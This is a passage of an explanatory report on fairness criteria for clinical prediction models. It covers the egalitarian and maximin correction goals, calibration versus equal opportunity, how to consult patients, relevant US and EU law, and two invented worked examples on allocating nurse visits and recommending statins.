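Hoche and colleagues turn these decisions into 12 action points for developers, from identifying sources of bias to retraining staff. They advise correcting a gap if it is large, affects many people or exposes them to serious harm. The developer must then choose between an egalitarian goal, which minimises the gap, and a "maximin" goal, which does as much as possible for the worst-off group. Suppose one correction gives two groups true positive rates of 82% and 80%, and another gives them 92% and 84%. The first is better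 under the egalitarian goal because the gap is smaller, and the second is better under maximin because the worst-off group has a higher rate. The case against levelling down applies to the egalitarian choice here, because both groups have lower rates than under the alternative.

If a developer cannot reduce bias without making the model worse than standard care, Hoche and colleagues would withhold it or restrict it to the groups for whom it works. This decision requires comparing care with and without the model. Suppose doctors alone detect 60% of cases in each group. A model that raises detection to 85% in Group 1 and 65% in Group 2 benefits them unequally, but withdrawing it would harm both groups. If the model instead lowered detection in Group 2 to 50%, the hospital should not use it for that group.

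None of the 12 action points involves asking patients. This matters in the Bern example, where the model missed 23 more episodes of circulatory failure per 1,000 patients among men than among women. The researchers suggest that a gap this small could be ethically acceptable, but male patients might disagree, since circulatory failure is life-threatening.

### Turning values into criteria

Some common demands correspond to criteria described earlier:

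| What a patient might say | Criterion |
|---|---|
| "Do not miss sick people in my group more often" | Equal opportunity |
| "Give me an accurate risk" | Calibration within groups |
| "Do not treat me differently because of my race" | No direct effect |
| "Do not hold poor access to care against me" | A limit on an indirect effect |

Unequal true positive rates do not prove that a model underserves a group. Ladin and colleagues simulated two million patients and a model that predicted each patient's true risk. The outcome affected 7.1% of group A and 13.0% of group B. At a 10% threshold, the model detected 42% of cases in group A and 78% in group B, because fewer people in group A had risks above 10%. Equalising these rates would move at least one group away from its best threshold.

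Hoche and colleagues recommend equal opportunity when a disease is more common in one group, because they consider this criterion unaffected by prevalence. Its formula does not contain prevalence, but the simulation shows that the true positive rate can still change with prevalence. The argument for requiring equal true positive rates is more convincing when a model misses cases because it lacks information about one group.

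Calibration is a suitable criterion when users want an accurate estimate of risk. One professional organisation quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* said that absolute risk usually matters most to patients and their families. But a calibrated model can still fail to separate high-risk from low-risk patients, so developers have to check that too.

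"Do not treat me differently because of my race" can mean at least two things. Ladin and colleagues distinguish anticlassification, the principle that decisions should not use race, from antisubordination, the principle that they should not leave a disadvantaged group worse off. A ban on direct effects satisfies anticlassification. But someone who means that their care should be as good as anyone else's may want the model to use race if leaving it out makes their prediction less accurate.

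The request about access to care can mean either raising or lowering a prediction. Suppose a patient would have a 12% risk with good access. Late treatment has raised the risk to 15%, but the patient's records omit some illnesses, so the model predicts 13%. Removing the whole effect of poor access would lower the prediction to 12%, and the patient could lose a place in a programme. Correcting only for the incomplete records would raise it to 15%, which is almost certainly what the patient wants.

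### Finding out what people want

A choice experiment, in which people choose repeatedly between options with different features, can show how they trade one harm against another. The options should be versions of the model that the hospital could adopt, each described by the number of people affected and the kind of error it makes. The hospital can then use the answers to set a decision threshold. If people consider one missed case as bad as 12 needless treatments, the ratio of harm to benefit is 1/12, which gives a threshold of 1/13, or 7.7%.

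Rogowski and John (2024), in *Preferences as fairness judgments*, explain why such results cannot settle what is fair. A popular judgement can still be unjust. People often form preferences while answering the questions, so the wording influences the result. Deprived people may also have stopped expecting care they could fairly claim. Rogowski and John propose that representatives of the affected groups deliberate on how much weight each consideration deserves, and that surveys be used to check the result. Deliberation also gives participants time to learn facts such as how few decisions would change if a model left out race. But it is slower than a survey, and confident speakers can dominate.

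To learn people's views on causal pathways, a hospital could show them a simple causal graph and ask, for each pathway from group to prediction, whether it is wrong that this happens and whether the prediction should take it into account. The questions must be separate because someone may answer yes to both. For example, it is wrong that poor access to care makes people sicker, but a model used to decide who gets a nurse should still count the illness. The facilitator could then show how each answer would change the prediction for an invented patient. Nobody appears to have published a test of this method with patients. The graph also reflects the assumptions of whoever drew it, so participants should be free to add arrows.

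The timing of the consultation also matters. The GUIDE panel held two patient focus groups but presented their feedback to its experts at the last of five meetings, so patients had little chance to change the questions.

### When groups disagree

Evidence may resolve the disagreements that are about facts. One respondent quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias* suggests building one model with demographic data and one without, then comparing the results. People who disagree about using race could then see how many patients in each group would get different advice.

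If the disagreement is about values, a shared decision can accommodate both sides because each patient can choose which information to use, but rationing cannot because one rule has to cover everyone. For such cases, GUIDE recommends a fair procedure that involves the people affected, makes the reasoning transparent, allows revisions and provides a way to appeal. The GUIDE panel required 75% agreement to protect minority views, but on a panel of 14 that still allows 11 members to overrule three. A hospital could also require separate support from representatives of each affected group, but any group could then block a change to an unfair rule.

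### What the law allows

In the US, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this to tools that support decisions about patient care. According to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, health providers must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use such tools. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* notes that the rule covers paper flowcharts as well as software. In October 2025 a court struck down the parts of the rule that extended it to gender identity. The court left the section on decision tools in place, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

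In July 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) stopped treating unintentional disparities as violations of Title VI, a related civil rights law that covers race in federally funded programmes. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports that HHS also removed a provision that let funded organisations give special consideration to race to reach underserved groups. The change applies only to Title VI, and its effect on enforcement of Section 1557 is unclear. For now, a hospital that corrects a label or improves its data probably takes less legal risk than one that sets a different threshold for each race.

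In the EU, the AI Act as adopted in 2024 lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, if they cannot otherwise detect and correct bias. Developers should check for later amendments. The permission helps only if the data exist, and Ladin and colleagues note that France and the Netherlands have laws against collecting data on race or ethnicity.

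### An invented model that allocates nurse visits

A health system has 20,000 patients and 500 places in a home nursing programme. Half the patients are in Group 1 and half are in Group 2, a racial minority. The system's model predicts emergency admissions to its own hospital. Many patients in Group 2 live far from the hospital and go elsewhere or stay at home when they are ill.

The model is used to ration care, so it matters which patients it selects. Its label, emergency admission, is doubtful because it depends on distance as well as illness. To check the label, nurses assess 1,000 random patients from each group with a fixed checklist of symptoms, blood pressure and ability to manage medicines. They find that 10% of Group 1 and 15% of Group 2 need visits. The 95% interval for this gap runs from about 2 to 8 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The records show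 a gap in the opposite direction, with emergency admissions for 9% of Group 1 and 7% of Group 2.

Equalising true positive rates for admissions would preserve this error. The developer should instead use the nurses' assessments as the label. The 250 patients who need visits are enough to train a simple model, or to identify which label already in the records best matches need. Changing the label also reduces the legal risk, because the model does not have to use race.

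The developer then compares the groups again. About 2,500 of the 20,000 patients need visits, but there are only 500 places. Even with a perfect model, only a fifth of the patients who need visits could get one, so a minimum true positive rate of 75% would be impossible. Equal opportunity is still achievable, and with a perfect model it would give 200 places to Group 1 and 300 to Group 2.

With a real model, the developer should look at the patients near the cut-off. If 15 of the last 50 people accepted from Group 1 need visits, compared with 25 of the first 50 turned away from Group 2, giving those 50 places to Group 2 would reach ten more people in need. Once the level of need near the cut-off is the same in both groups, moving more places to Group 2 would reach fewer people in need overall. Whether to give Group 2 that priority is for patients from both groups to discuss.

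Because the cause is partly known, the developer can run a simple check on the pathway through access. If patients who live far away still get lower scores than nearby patients with the same assessed need, distance is still biasing their scores downward. This check does not require estimating every direct and indirect effect. If the health system cannot afford the assessments, it should not use the model to turn anyone away, and clinicians should continue to refer patients themselves.

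### An invented heart-risk score

A clinic uses a score to help patients decide whether to take statins, and recommends them when the predicted ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is above 10%. The score does not use race. Among patients with a predicted risk of 9%, 8% of Group 1 and 12% of Group 2 have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Group 2 makes up a quarter of these patients.

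This is a shared decision, and statins are not scarce, so calibration comes first. The label is fairly reliable because hospitals record most heart attacks and strokes, but earlier treatment may have distorted it. Suppose statins reduce risk by a quarter, and 40% of Group 1 and 10% of Group 2 took them during the study. If both groups had an untreated risk of 12%, their recorded risks would be 10.8% and 11.7%. Treatment could therefore explain about one point of the four-point gap, so the developer should estimate risk without statins before making other changes.

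The developer should then look for better predictors. If adding kidney function and neighbourhood deprivation changed the average predictions to 8.2% for Group 1 and 11.4% for Group 2, most of the error would be gone, and the clinic could reasonably leave race out. If the error remained, race would probably meet GUIDE's conditions, because including it would move many Group 2 patients from below the threshold to above it.

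At that point, giving patients an accurate risk conflicts with not treating them differently because of their race. The clinic can let each patient choose between the two. A doctor could tell a Group 2 patient that about 9 in 100 people with their results have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, that the figure is 12 in 100 among Group 2 patients with the same results, and that nobody fully knows why the figures differ. The patient could then decide which figure to use. Many doctors lack the time for this conversation, and some patients may not want to choose, so the clinic would also need a default, and the more accurate figure is the better one.

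Removing indirect effects would be a mistake here, because patients whose risk comes from disadvantage still need treatment. But if the clinic later used the same score to ration cardiology appointments, calibration would no longer be enough. The clinic would also have to examine how appointments were distributed between the groups.
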